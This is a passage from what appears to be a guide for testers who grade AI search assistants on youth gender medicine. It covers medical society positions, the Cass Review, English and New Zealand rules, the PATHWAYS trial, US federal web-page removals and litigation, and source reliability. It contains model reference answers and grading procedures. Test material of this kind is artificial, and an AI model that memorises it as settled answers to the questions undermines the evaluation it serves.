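| American Medical Association (AMA) | 2026 annual meeting | Policy of its House of Delegates | Supports access, counts surgery as part of the care and sets no minimum age |
| American Society of Plastic Surgeons (ASPS) | 3 February 2026 | Position statement | Surgeons should delay chest, genital and facial surgery until at least 19 |

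A press statement can confirm that a position hasn't changed, but it's a poor substitute for the guideline. Before using the AAP, WPATH or Endocrine Society rows, a tester should open the organisation's own document and record its title, edition and date.

ASPS's recommendation covers only surgery, although its statement found "insufficient evidence demonstrating a favorable risk-benefit ratio" for both hormonal and surgical treatment. LifeSiteNews, which campaigns against the treatments, quotes that passage in *UK's NHS will stop prescribing transgender drugs for minors*. The Advocate reports that ASPS also said it was not issuing a clinical practice guideline and that it opposes criminal penalties for providing care. A lawmaker who cites ASPS to support a felony ban on puberty blockers is therefore going well beyond the statement.

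The AMA's position is the hardest to report because it appeared to change twice in five months. On 4 February it said it agreed with ASPS that surgery on minors "should be generally deferred to adulthood". It also said it still supported access to care. HealthDay told families that the AMA "now advises" waiting for most surgery.

In March the chair of the AMA's board, David Aizuss, wrote that the response "was intended to preserve — not diminish — access to gender-affirming care". The AMA said the February wording answered press enquiries and did not change its policy, according to Newsmax's *AMA Walks Back Remarks on Teen Gender Surgeries* (2026). City Journal reports that the AMA accused the New York Times of misrepresenting it, and that the newspaper defended its coverage in a fact-check. The House of Delegates then adopted "Gender Affirming Healthcare and Research", the policy in the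 table, at the annual meeting in Chicago.

Only the last of these is a formal policy, so it should come first in an answer. The answer should also include the February sentence, with its date, because Aizuss's explanation doesn't clearly withdraw the advice to defer surgery. A fair summary would be "The AMA supports access to these treatments and sets no minimum age. In February 2026 it told reporters that surgery should generally wait until adulthood, and later said this had not changed its policy." A tester should confirm the policy's wording with the AMA, since City Journal opposes the policy.

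These positions could change again. Walker (2026) reported in *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care* that in October 2026 the federal health department demanded answers from medical organisations about their support for the treatments. Campaign groups with names like those of medical societies also issue statements, and an assistant should not count them among the organisations in the table.

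### The Cass Review

In 2020 NHS England commissioned the paediatrician Hilary Cass to review its gender services for children and young people. She published an interim report in 2022 and the final report in April 2024. The University of York carried out a systematic review of hormone studies for her.

Her main finding on puberty blockers was that the evidence for them was very weak. She also criticised the treatment at the national clinic, recommended new regional centres, and called for a research programme that would follow patients into adulthood. She advised "extreme caution" and a "clear clinical rationale" for starting hormones before 18, but did not call for a ban.

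The UK Department of Health and Social Care (2024) misdescribed what Cass had recommended about prescribing puberty blockers when it published the results of a consultation on them in December 2024. It corrected the sentence on 9 October 2025. During those ten months, an assistant could have repeated the error and cited an official source for it.

The British Medical Association and WPATH have criticised the review, according to *NHS blocks new referrals for gender-affirming hormone treatment for under 18s* (2026), an article in the Irish LGBTQ publication GCN. The article also reports the complaint that the review left out relevant research and departed from standard scientific practice.

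Other reviewers reached conclusions about hormones similar to the Cass Review's. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence found very limited evidence in 2021, before Cass reported, and NHS England's new reviews found the same afterwards. This agreement makes it less likely that one team's choices produced the result. But all of these reviews come from the English health system, and reviewers who apply similar criteria will exclude similar studies.

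The newest reviews have also drawn criticism. In May 2026, 85 clinicians, researchers and academics wrote to NHS England about the reviews' ethics, methods and procedure, according to a letter from the trans campaign group TransActual (2026). TransActual argues that NHS England duplicated the York review and overrode Cass's own recommendations on hormones. Human Rights Watch's *NHS England Blocks Access to Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapies* (2026) cites a different systematic review from 2024 that linked hormones with reduced gender dysphoria and identified no harmful health outcomes. Those results don't contradict a finding of low certainty, since an association can be real even if the studies showing it are weak.

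Opponents of the treatments have criticised Cass too. In *How Cass Moved From Equipoise to Advocacy*, published by the campaign group Genspect, Hollowood praises the review's restraint but objects to a later parliamentary briefing in which Cass supported the puberty blocker trial. Cass argued that "more children will be harmed if we do not do the study", partly because some children already get drugs from unregulated providers. Hollowood replies that the trial won't measure whether it reduces that harm. An assistant should not present quotations from the briefing, which are part of the debate over the trial, as findings of the 2024 review.

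### The US health department's report

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own report in May 2025 and released another version in November, after peer review. An assistant that cites the report should name the version, because criticism of the May version may not apply to the later one.

ASPS cited both the HHS report and the Cass Review in February 2026. The Advocate describes the HHS report as promoting conversion therapy, meaning attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It adds that advocates and experts accuse both documents of misinformation and of ignoring studies that show benefits. An answer should attribute these serious charges to the people who make them.

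The department is also a regulator with a position on the treatments, and Secretary Kennedy issued his declaration against them a month after the peer-reviewed version of the report appeared. The Oregon ruling against the declaration was based on legal authority and procedure, so it provides little evidence about the report's quality. Peer review also does not make the report a clinical guideline.

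### England's rules on puberty blockers and hormones

England has different rules for the two kinds of drug. A government order prohibits supplying puberty blockers to under-18s without an NHS prescription, so they can't get them privately. The NHS had already stopped prescribing them for gender incongruence, its term for a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their registered sex. The order exempts supply for authorised clinical trials. It took effect at the start of 2025 and was still in force on 31 July 2026, according to Chamberlain.

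The NHS in England paused new hormone referrals for 16- and 17-year-olds on 9 March 2026. Until then, a patient of that age with persistent gender dysphoria could start hormones if a national panel of specialists endorsed the referral. The medical news site Pulse reports that those already taking hormones may continue if they, a parent or guardian, and their lead clinician agree in writing that it is in the patient's best interests. The pause doesn't cover private doctors or the health services of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to Human Rights Watch.

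NHS England proposes to make the change permanent. Its consultation closed on 7 June 2026, and on 5 October TransActual still described the policy as a proposal. The accurate description is therefore "paused for new patients, with a decision pending as of 5 October 2026".

An assistant could easily miss this, because official documents support three different answers:

- Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Clinical commissioning policy*, in a copy from July 2025, describes hormones as available "from around their 16th birthday". That was right at the time.
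- NHS England's *Clinical commissioning policy* still contains the sentence "NHS England will commission this intervention", below a notice that the policy is on hold.
- NHS England's *Clinical Commissioning Policy Proposition* (2026) describes hormones as "not available as a routine commissioning treatment option". The wording looks final, but the document is a draft for consultation.

A model that receives one passage from any of them without the title or the notice will give a confident answer that is out of date or premature.

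### The planned English trial

The PATHWAYS trial is meant to fill the evidence gap that Cass identified. In the sponsors' original plan, 226 participants under 16 would receive puberty blockers. Half, chosen at random, would start immediately and the rest after a year. Researchers would compare the two groups over two years, mainly using a quality-of-life questionnaire. They would also measure bone density, cognition and mental health, and would follow about 300 other young people who don't take the drugs.

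The design limits what the trial can show. Participants will know whether they are receiving the drug, which could affect how they answer a questionnaire. Because the second group starts after a year, the trial mostly tests the timing of treatment. The MHRA advised that researchers might need to follow participants for up to 20 years to learn about fertility, bone health and sexual function.

Its approval has been unsettled as well:

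1. In November 2025 the MHRA and a research ethics committee approved the trial.
2. In February 2026 the MHRA's new chief medical officer proposed a minimum age of 14 and more safety monitoring, and the trial was on hold by 20 February. He later withdrew from the process after the health department learned of his social media posts about the rights of women and trans people.
3. In June 2026 both bodies approved a modified plan. Health Research Authority's *An update on the PATHWAYS TRIAL* (2026) notes that the ethics committee attached conditions. MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial* lists clearer rules for stopping treatment over bone health, cognition or vaginal bleeding. The minimum age is now 11 for participants registered female at birth and 12 for those registered male, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Minimum age set for puberty blockers trial* (2026).
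4. On 31 July 2026 the High Court refused to let a parents' group and two campaigners challenge the approvals.

Preparatory work was due to start the next day, but no child was likely to receive drugs before November 2026, so the two-year comparison is unlikely to finish before late 2028. In December 2026 a tester would need to ask the sponsors whether any child had begun treatment.

The pause on hormones complicates the trial. The MHRA recognised that many participants would want blockers as a step towards hormones. If hormones are unavailable before 18, a child who joins at 11 could spend seven years on blockers. King's College London first considered the hormone decision irrelevant, but the MHRA disagreed and made access to treatment after the trial a critical part of its assessment.

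The court's decision is also easy to overstate. The High Court's *Bayswater Press Summary* (2026) explains that the judge asked whether the regulators had acted lawfully, and did not decide whether he agreed with them. It would therefore be false to say "High Court backs puberty blockers". A summary that says only "Puberty blockers are banned in England" omits the trial.

### New Zealand, Sweden and Finland

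New Zealand kept wider access. In November 2025 its government made regulations banning new prescriptions of puberty blockers for young people with gender dysphoria from 19 December, but a judge blocked their enforcement two days before that date. The High Court set the regulations aside on 21 October 2026 in *Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa Inc v Minister of Health* (Justice La Hood, 2026). The ban never took effect, but an assistant that retrieved only the November announcement would report that it had.

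The court found that the government had not consulted properly and that the regulations discriminated against young people with gender-related health needs. It accepted that restricting access for some patients had a rational basis but considered a complete ban on new prescriptions disproportionate, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court*. The ruling leaves room for narrower limits. To give a current answer, a search assistant should also check for an appeal or new regulations.

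Many arguments for restriction cite Sweden and Finland. An opinion piece in the American magazine City Journal groups them with the United Kingdom as countries where systematic reviews led to "medical practice reversals". That phrase doesn't establish that Sweden or Finland has a legal ban. For each country, a reference answer should cite the national health authority directly for its current recommendation, including the date, the treatments covered and any exceptions.

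### Checking "all major medical organisations agree"

An explainer from 2022 or 2023 may have been a reasonable summary when it appeared. In December 2026, a tester could check five typical lines from one as follows.

- "All major medical organisations agree." Replace "all" with names and dates. The AAP, AMA and WPATH expressed support for access in 2026, while ASPS advised against surgery before 19 and questioned the evidence for drugs. "Major" has no fixed meaning, and a writer can keep the sentence true by leaving ASPS out.
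- "They support gender-affirming care for minors." Name the treatment. The AAP supports access to care but makes no blanket recommendation for surgery.
- "The care is medically necessary and evidence-based." Split the sentence. "Medically necessary" is the AMA's position, and the source for it is an AMA policy. "Evidence-based" is a claim about studies, and it needs a systematic review of the particular treatment.
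- "Puberty blockers are reversible." Attribute it and say what it covers. Human Rights Watch still called them "widely considered reversible" in March 2026. The chair of the ethics committee that approved the English trial told the court that the long-term effects were unknown. Puberty may resume when a patient stops the drug, but that doesn't settle whether there are lasting effects on bone or the brain.
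- "In England, hormones are available from 16." This was true for some NHS patients until 9 March 2026 and is now true only of those already in treatment. Private care is a separate question.

The opposite claim, that medical organisations have turned against the treatments, fails the same check. It extends ASPS's advice on surgery to all medical organisations and all the treatments, and leaves out the policy the AMA's delegates adopted months later.

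### Checking "Europe has banned it"

Every word of this claim needs checking. The evidence usually offered for it tends to be a handful of national decisions, none of which shows a common European rule. Even within the United Kingdom, the pause on new hormone referrals applies only to the NHS in England.

People use "banned" for both legal prohibitions and decisions about what a public service provides. England's order on puberty blockers is a legal prohibition, so a private clinic that ignores it breaks the law. The hormone pause is a decision about NHS care. In a question like "Is it banned?", "it" could also mean blockers, hormones or surgery, and the English decisions on blockers and hormones don't cover surgery.

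The assistant would do better to write, "England prohibits private supply of puberty blockers to under-18s, allows them for gender incongruence only in an authorised trial, and paused new NHS hormone referrals for 16- and 17-year-olds in March 2026." If the user asks about Europe as a whole, the assistant has to look up each country or say which ones it checked.

Claims about Australia need the same care because rules differ within the country. Queensland and the Northern Territory have restricted blockers and hormones, and Queensland's ban runs until 2030, according to OUTinPerth's *UK High Court clears the way for puberty blocker trial to proceed*. The federal government has commissioned a national review, with interim advice on puberty blockers expected during 2026. An assistant that told a family in Perth "Australia has banned puberty blockers" would misinform them, because Perth is in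 Western Australia.

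## Reading federal health pages that were removed, restored or rewritten

An assistant looking for US government advice on puberty blockers may retrieve a federal fact sheet that lists them as "Reversible". The federal health department (HHS) published the fact sheet in 2022 and now opposes the treatments. In early 2025, federal health agencies removed a large number of pages, then restored many of them because a court ordered it. Whether a page appears on a government website is therefore weak evidence of current policy. Anyone grading an assistant's answer has to find out when the text was written and whether any rule supports it.

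### From the executive order to the notices

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, eight days before the order on treating patients under 19. Order 14168 made it federal policy to recognise two sexes, male and female, and directed agencies to remove any statement, form or message that promotes what the president calls "gender ideology". Agencies had 120 days to report on their progress.

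The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) set a far shorter deadline. In a memo of 29 January, it gave every agency until 5 pm on 31 January to take down websites and social media accounts that "inculcate or promote gender ideology". Agencies also had to withdraw such documents and make sure their forms used "sex" and not "gender". HHS sent its own instructions to staff on the day of the deadline.

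The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then removed, without warning, pages and datasets on subjects such as HIV, contraception, youth risk behaviour and the design of clinical trials. The CDC later posted a statement saying it was changing its website to follow the president's orders.

Doctors for America, a group of physicians and medical trainees, sued on 4 February, and Judge John D. Bates granted a temporary restraining order a week later. *Order* (Bates, 2025) gave the agencies until 11:59 that night to restore the 30 January versions of the pages the group had listed, and until 14 February to restore other material that the group's members used in treating patients.

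The agencies restored pages but put a notice at the top. 404 Media's *Trump Admin Adds Note Rejecting 'Gender Ideology'* (2025) prints the full text of the version dated 14 February. In that version, HHS says a court order requires it to restore the page and calls anything there that promotes gender ideology "extremely inaccurate". It also says gender ideology harms children "by promoting their chemical and surgical mutilation", and that the administration and the department reject the page. QNotes Carolinas (2025) quotes an earlier version with the same wording, dated 11 February.

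Many pages with the notice had little to do with treating minors. 404 Media found it on FDA guidance about recruiting underrepresented groups to clinical trials, and on a page linking to a survey of substance use among gay, lesbian and bisexual adolescents. An assistant shouldn't assume that a page with the notice discusses puberty blockers or surgery.

### The arguments over the removals

In its request for the restraining order, Doctors for America (2025) argued that the agencies had given no warning or reasoned explanation and had acted on an unlawful memo. Two of its members described the effect on their work. Stephanie Liou, a doctor in Chicago, would have used CDC material to deal with a chlamydia outbreak at a high school. Reshma Ramachandran, at Yale, had to search for other sources on contraception during appointments that typically last 20 minutes. Neither doctor's complaint was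 about youth gender medicine, so the evidence that persuaded the court has almost no bearing on the merits of those treatments.

The agencies' lawyers argued that a court could not review the removals. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a court can generally review only a final agency action. The lawyers argued that maintaining a website isn't an agency action, and that these removals weren't final anyway, since the agencies hadn't said the pages would stay down and had already restored some. They also denied that the doctors had suffered a legal injury. Bates wrote in February that each of these threshold arguments had substance but none prevailed.

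The administration also had a case on the substance. A president may change what the government tells the public, and this one regards the removed material as false and harmful to children and women. Bates accepted that the government may change its message. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies' Webpages, Data* (2025) quotes him as writing that it "is free to say what it wants, including about 'gender ideology'", provided it follows the procedures Congress has laid down. He did not rule on whether the removed material was false or harmful.

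### What Judge Bates decided in July 2025

Bates signed his final ruling on 2 July and the clerk entered it on 3 July, so accounts of the case give both dates. By then San Francisco had joined the plaintiffs, and they had added seven more health agencies to the lawsuit.

Bates first considered whether the OPM memo was binding. OPM had called it "Initial Guidance" in the title, but the memo set out eleven tasks and required agencies to report back within 48 hours, a deadline OPM bolded and underlined. Bates concluded that the memo was an order and that Congress had not given OPM the authority to issue it.

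He also found both the memo and the HHS instructions "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not properly reasoned through. Law&Crime's *'Ill-conceived from the beginning'* (2025) quotes this part of the opinion at length. The agencies had for decades given clinicians free information and encouraged them to rely on it, so they had to weigh that reliance before removing the information, and they hadn't. They also hadn't explained the two-day deadline, although the president had left them time for a careful review, and they had deleted whole pages where removing a word or a sentence might have been enough.

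The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) vacated both directives, sent them back to the agencies, and required HHS and its agencies to restore pages that the plaintiffs relied on. A federal court in Massachusetts had already ruled against the same memo in May, in *Schiff v. OPM*. The plaintiffs told Bates about that ruling in Doctors for America's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025).

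The government won on a separate count about the removals, though this made little practical difference once the court had struck down the directives. It also kept its notices. A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury. The missing pages had caused one by reducing the time doctors had with patients, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, Bates found that the plaintiffs had alleged no sufficient injury from the notices. He therefore did not decide whether the notices were accurate or lawful, and an assistant would be wrong to write that a court had approved them.

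The ruling is narrower than Bloomberg Law's headline that Trump was "barred" from removing the pages. Bates denied the request for a preliminary injunction as moot, and his order contains no general ban on future removals. Healthcare Dive reports that he expressly left the agencies free to go "back to the drawing board" and write a lawful policy with similar aims. Changes to HHS pages since then may therefore be legal.

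The government did not appeal before the deadline. The Clearinghouse still marks the case "ongoing", but its copy of the docket, updated in July 2026, ends with the final compliance report of December 2025. A model that reads only the label could wrongly tell a user that the dispute over the pages is unresolved.

### The review of 222 pages

The July order covered only pages that the plaintiffs had listed and that an agency had removed or substantially changed because of the two directives, which is narrower than most summaries suggest. Agencies could leave down pages they had removed for other reasons, as well as pages that neither the doctors nor San Francisco used, which may include some written for parents. The order didn't apply to departments outside HHS.

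In February the agencies had to return pages to their versions of 30 January, the day after OPM issued its memo. Bates's July order also changed that target to the first minute of 29 January, which excludes any edits an agency made on the day of the memo. Two archived copies of a restored page could therefore differ slightly and both comply with the order in force at the time.

The plaintiffs supplied a list of 212 pages and datasets on 11 July. A week later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' First Compliance Report* (2025), the agencies had complied on 67 of them and decided that another six fell outside the order. The agencies' lawyers blamed the pace on staffing and the layers of approval needed to change a government website. The list later grew to 222, and on 12 December the department's *Defendants' Final Compliance Report* (2025) declared the process complete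 for all of them. A July news report that the court had "restored" the pages was therefore describing an order that the agencies took five more months to carry out.

Doctors for America's *Federal Government Restores Access to Critical Public Health Data* (2025) gives a different figure, 195 restored websites. The two numbers are probably compatible, because the 222 are all the entries that the agencies reviewed and the 195 are those that the group describes as covered by the order. The agencies presumably judged the other 27 to be outside it. They were judging their own conduct, but the plaintiffs' lawyers seem satisfied with the result. Public Citizen's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* describes the last report as showing that the agencies had restored the pages they unlawfully took down.

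Neither figure is a count of individual web pages. When the plaintiffs listed a homepage, they meant everything beneath it too, and the agencies generally treated a PDF or spreadsheet as part of any listed page that linked directly to it. A tester who can't find a document on the list can look for the page that links to it.

### The Washington settlement

Nine health care organisations, led by the Washington State Medical Association, filed a second lawsuit in Seattle on 20 May 2025. They challenged removals made under Order 14168 and, unlike Doctors for America, removals made under the president's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The judge, Lauren King, had blocked part of the order on treating patients under 19 a few months earlier.

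She never ruled on the claims because the parties settled. They told her in August that they had reached an agreement, and she dismissed the case on 26 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Washington State Medical Association v. Kennedy* lists the relief as "Unknown", and the dismissal order contains no terms. A tester would need to read the agreement to find out whether it covers a given page. An assistant can report that the agencies settled but shouldn't write that a second court found the removals unlawful.

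KFF's *Overview of President Trump's Executive Actions Impacting LGBTQ+ Health* states, with appropriate caution, that the removed data "appears to have been restored". This describes the collection as a whole and can't establish the status of a particular page on a particular day.

### Edits without an announcement

Readers are much less likely to notice a changed sentence than a missing page, which at least produces an error message, and the agencies have promised very little warning of changes. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to give adequate notice before they substantially change or withdraw a significant information product. But in May 2025, the defendants in the Doctors for America case reported that none of the pages they had reviewed fell under that requirement. They offered to give notice before changing four pages, and said they would keep modifying, archiving or removing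 the others as Order 14168 required.

The July ruling superseded that plan for the pages on the plaintiffs' list. For other pages, a tester should assume that an agency could change the text without any indication on the page.

Small edits can matter most in datasets. OPM had told agencies to use "sex" in place of "gender" on their forms. If a survey asked teenagers for their gender and an agency later renamed that column "sex", the numbers would be the same, but the label would misdescribe the question. A transgender boy who had answered "male" would appear in the data as male by sex. An assistant that drew a figure from the relabelled table would cite an official source accurately but misstate what the figure measured. For any statistic about transgender young people, a tester should compare the column headings with the original questionnaire.

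### What a restored page establishes

Restored pages are not a reliable guide to current HHS policy, and the clearest example is from December 2025. On December 12, the department's lawyers reported that it had finished restoring pages. On December 18, the health secretary stated in *Declaration of the Secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services* (Kennedy, 2025) that the treatments were neither safe nor effective for minors with gender dysphoria. A search that week could have returned both the declaration and a restored page, each on an HHS website and apparently current.

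The dates on a restored page can also mislead. The February 2025 notice includes the words "required to restore this website as of February 14, 2025". That date is the court's deadline. The agency wrote the text below the notice no later than 30 January 2025, and possibly years earlier. Software will make an old page look newer than it is if it takes the publication date from the most recent date on the page or from a file date that reflects the day of restoration.

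An assistant can also miss the notice if the model receives only a later passage of the page. It would then write "HHS recommends" about text that HHS has rejected. Treating the notice as law is the opposite error, because the notice records the administration's opinion of the page and does not change anyone's right to treatment or coverage.

The table gives the conclusions that a tester can safely draw from what is online.

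| What the tester finds | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Old text under a court-order notice | HHS published this text by January 2025 and has since rejected it | The department's current documents and the rule in force |
| Old text and no notice | Very little; the agency may have restored the page, overlooked it or never changed it | Archived copies and the list of 222 |
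| New text at an old address | The agency rewrote the page between two archived copies | Whether a rule changed or only the description of it |
| A redirect or an error message | The agency moved or withdrew the page | Whether the law or guideline that the page described still stands |

The last row matters for questions about coverage because deleting or restoring a web page does not change whether the regulation or policy it describes is in effect.

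In the Bates ruling, a court found the removals unlawful because of how the government ordered them. Bates wrote that the problem was "not so much the underlying policy decision" as the way the agencies had carried it out. Supporters of the treatments could wrongly cite the ruling as a finding that the removed information was correct, and an assistant that retrieved a press release from the winning side might repeat that claim.

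### The fact sheet of 2022

The federal document most likely to mislead on this subject is HHS Office of Population Affairs' *Gender-Affirming Care and Young People* (2022). In two pages, it describes early gender-affirming care as "crucial to overall health and well-being" for transgender and nonbinary children and adolescents, and states that research shows it improves their mental health. A table sorts the care into four kinds:

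- Social affirmation, such as a new name or hairstyle, is "Reversible" and suitable at any age.
- Puberty blockers are "Reversible" and used during puberty.
- Hormone therapy is "Partially reversible" and used from early adolescence onward.
- Surgery is "Not reversible" and typically for adults, or case by case in adolescence.

The table is easy for a search assistant to use because each row gives a short, definite answer to a common question, but no row has a date or a rating of the evidence.

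The same office later helped release a very different document. In a press release of 1 May 2025, HHS (2025) announced its review of treatments for gender dysphoria in minors and named the Office of Population Affairs as one of the two offices that had released it. An assistant therefore can't use the publisher to choose between the two documents. It has to know that the review is three years newer and that the department's leaders have since acted against the treatments.

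Other agencies' pages can keep an old document in circulation. A copy of the Indian Health Service's *Gender-Affirming Care and Trans Health* page, stored on 22 February 2025, lists the fact sheet first among its resources for patients. The Indian Health Service is part of HHS and provides care to Native Americans. The same list also includes a guide for transgender minors who live in states with bans and want treatment at the service's clinics or tribal clinics. If a search index still held this copy in December 2026, an assistant could tell a family that those clinics offer the treatments, based on a link almost two years old.

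### A reading procedure

1. Capture the live page. Save the whole page with its address and the date, and note whether the address redirected to a different one. Save any linked PDF separately, because a notice on the web page may be missing from the file.
2. Read the top and the bottom. Look for a notice, a publication date and a "last reviewed" date. A review date shows when the agency last recorded checking the page, and a restored page may have brought its old one back with it.
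3. Compare archived versions. Choose one copy from before 20 January 2025, one from the first ten days of February 2025, one from after the restoration and the most recent available. Run the text through a comparison tool, since a single changed word is easy to miss by eye.
4. For an HHS page, check the spreadsheet attached to the final compliance report, which records how the agencies dealt with each page on the plaintiffs' list.
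5. Find the rule behind the page. Identify the statute, regulation or guideline that the page describes and answer from that. If there isn't one, treat the page as a record of what the agency thought when it wrote it.

The usual source for the third step is the Wayback Machine, a public collection of dated web pages run by the non-profit Internet Archive. Bates's February opinion cites one of its copies for the CDC's statement about modifying its website. Each copy's address contains a 14-digit number that gives the date and time of capture, from year to second, in Universal Time. The number in the opinion is 20250205035604, which is just before 4 am on 5 February, or the evening of 4 February in Washington. The time difference could matter for a page that changed close to a court's midnight deadline.

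Archived copies rarely show exactly when a page was edited. If a copy from 28 January has a paragraph and the next copy, from 3 February, lacks it, the agency removed the paragraph sometime in those six days. Comparing the copies also doesn't show why the agency removed it. A missing copy doesn't prove that a page was offline, because the archive may not have tried to save it. Archives often miss datasets that load only when a user runs a query, so testers should keep their own copies of any they depend on.

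### Working through the fact sheet

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks an assistant, "Does the US government recommend puberty blockers for teenagers?" The assistant says yes, explains that HHS considers early care crucial and the blockers reversible, and cites the fact sheet.

The tester opens the citation and saves the file. Its web address shows that it is in a February 2025 folder on the Office of Population Affairs website. The first court-ordered restorations happened that month. The date fits a restoration but doesn't prove one, since the office could have uploaded the file for another reason. The PDF's text contains no notice, so even a model that received the entire document would have had no warning.

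The text has no publication date either, but the newest studies in its footnotes are from 2021. It also refers readers to the WPATH standards of care under the title of their seventh edition, which WPATH replaced in September 2022. That reference was more than two years out of date when the fact sheet was removed, and the restored January 2025 version still has it.

For comparison, the tester needs a copy from before 2025. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, has the 2022 file from the HHS Office of Population Affairs on its website. The file's opening paragraphs match the government's February 2025 file word for word. The two publishers had opposed interests in 2022, so the match makes tampering with that passage unlikely, even though a campaign group would normally be a poor source for a government document. The tester would run the rest of both files through a comparison tool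 before relying on the table.

The next step is to check the compliance spreadsheet. If it lists the fact sheet or a page linking to it, the entry should show whether the agencies considered it subject to the order. If it lists neither, the reason for the February upload remains unknown, and the tester should record that instead of calling the file a restored page.

The final step is to check whether a rule backs the page. No rule backs the fact sheet, an information leaflet that cites studies and medical societies but never required doctors or insurers to do anything. The department's current position has to come from newer documents, chiefly its 2025 review and the secretary's declaration, along with the April 2026 court ruling that blocked the declaration.

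The assistant's answer is therefore wrong, though it represents its source correctly. A reference answer could read: "No. In 2022 HHS published a fact sheet that supported these treatments and described puberty blockers as reversible. The department now opposes the treatments for minors with gender dysphoria. Its secretary declared in December 2025 that they were neither safe nor effective, but a federal court blocked that declaration in April 2026."

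If the same person asks whether Medicaid will pay, the assistant needs the federal funding rule that took effect on 13 October 2026 and the current policy of the patient's state, rather than the fact sheet.

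## Which sources assistants retrieve and who publishes them

A federal fact sheet has a well-known publisher, but other sources on youth gender medicine have names that reveal little about who runs them. Before relying on a citation, a tester needs to know who published the page and what that publisher is likely to get right.

### What each type of publisher is good for

| Type | Examples | Reliable for | Less reliable for |
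|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts | Tennessee's SB1, the Medicaid funding rule, an injunction | What the rule requires, of whom and from when | Whether a later order has changed it |
| Government announcements | CMS press releases, state attorneys general | The fact that an agency acted, and its stated reasons | The other side's case |
| Medical bodies | AAP, AMA, ASPS | Their own position on a given date | The law, and the positions of other bodies |
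| Legal trackers | KFF, Movement Advancement Project | Finding a statute and comparing states | Anything after the last update |
| News outlets | Associated Press, HealthDay, KBIA | Who did or said what, and when | The exact scope of a rule |
| Encyclopedias | Wikipedia | Background and links to primary sources | Current status, since anyone may edit the text at any time |
| Advocacy sources for access | TransActual, Gender Justice | Their own position and early news of cases | Their opponents' views, and the overall state of the evidence |
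| Advocacy sources for restriction | Genspect, LGB Courage Coalition | Their own position and early news of cases | Their opponents' views, and the overall state of the evidence |

A tester can use the type of publisher to decide which mistakes to look for, but not to determine whether a particular sentence is true. For example, LGB Courage Coalition, a campaign group, was more accurate about Missouri's ban than KBIA, a public radio station.

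Some publishers belong to two types. The Movement Advancement Project runs a legal tracker and also supports LGBTQ rights. The Advocate and LifeSiteNews both report news, and each openly takes a side. A tester should therefore record the kind of document separately from the publisher's position on the treatments. A tester who rejected sources under a single label such as "biased" would discard a good report of a court date along with a poor summary of the research.

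An advocacy source is most useful when it reports something against its own interest, as Gender Justice did when it announced that its side had lost in North Dakota.

### The Academy and the College

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) is the main professional association of US paediatricians, with about 67,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has only hundreds. A group of paediatricians founded the College in 2002, after the Academy endorsed adoption by same-sex couples. The Academy supports access to gender treatments for minors, and the College opposes it.

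The organizations' names don't help readers tell them apart. Several large US medical societies are called colleges, including the American College of Surgeons and the American College of Physicians. Britain's main professional body for pediatrics is the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, so a British reader could easily mistake the American College of Pediatricians for its US counterpart.

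A mix-up can start with a user who asks what "the American paediatricians' association" recommends, or with a news report that mentions "a paediatricians' group" without naming it. If a model receives a single passage from the College's website that uses only the name "the College", it might fill in the better-known name. The assistant would then attribute the College's position to the Academy, which advises the opposite.

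Even an answer that names both bodies correctly can mislead. "Paediatric organisations disagree about these treatments" is true, but it omits that one organisation has around a hundred times as many members as the other. Membership size matters when the question is what paediatricians' organisations advise, though it doesn't determine who is right about the evidence. An assistant can give each body's size and position in a clause.

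### Beers's searches in 2025

Google's AI Overviews have cited the College on this subject. *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* (Beers, 2025) describes the overview returned for the search "long-term effects of transitioning". The overview drew on peer-reviewed papers, government medical agencies, universities and news outlets, but its sentence on mood swings, anxiety and depression linked to a College blog post titled "Transgender Interventions Harm Children".

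On 7 May 2025, the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit, published an essay by Anna Beers, a postdoctoral researcher who studies disinformation. She calls the College "one of the US's most radical purveyors of anti-LGBTQ+ disinformation" and asks how Google came to treat it as a trusted source.

Most of her evidence concerns detransition, returning to live as one's original sex after a gender transition. She searched for "how many trans people detransition", one of the ten most popular searches related to the word over the previous five years. The overview first described the rate as low, then stated that there was "no definitive consensus due to limitations in research". Its only source for the second statement was a blog post by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM) titled "Accurate Transition Regret and Detransition Rates Are Unknown". The rest of the overview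 described individual studies and criticised their methods.

The same overview cited three peer-reviewed articles. SEGM had paid the open-access fees that made two of them free to read. One of those two argued that existing research on detransition rates is flawed, and the other argued that the rate is higher than most reports suggest. One of the three articles had an author whose only listed affiliation was SEGM.

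These payments can affect an overview even if every article is sound. A search system can read the full text of a free article but often only the summary of one behind a paywall. If a group pays to make articles that support its view free to read, and nobody does the same for the others, the text available to the system will lean towards that view. Beers points out that restricting an assistant to peer-reviewed literature wouldn't remove this effect.

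Beers also found that Google's overview for "detransition rate" gave entirely different percentages from the one for "detransition rates" and cited different sources. A developer can dismiss a bad example by saying that a slightly different query would have gone better, so she tried 20 more queries about the rate of detransition. Google produced an overview for 18 of them, and all 18 cited at least one source that SEGM ran, was sponsoring or had previously sponsored.

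Beers chose the 18 queries herself, and they all concern one narrow question on which SEGM has published and sponsored a good deal. Finding a source linked to SEGM in all 18 overviews therefore doesn't establish how common such overviews are across everything people ask about detransition rates. If she had drawn the queries at random from that wider set, the true share would very likely be above 80%. She also doesn't report what share of all the cited sources had a link to SEGM, and an overview with one such source among eight would count the same as an overview with seven.

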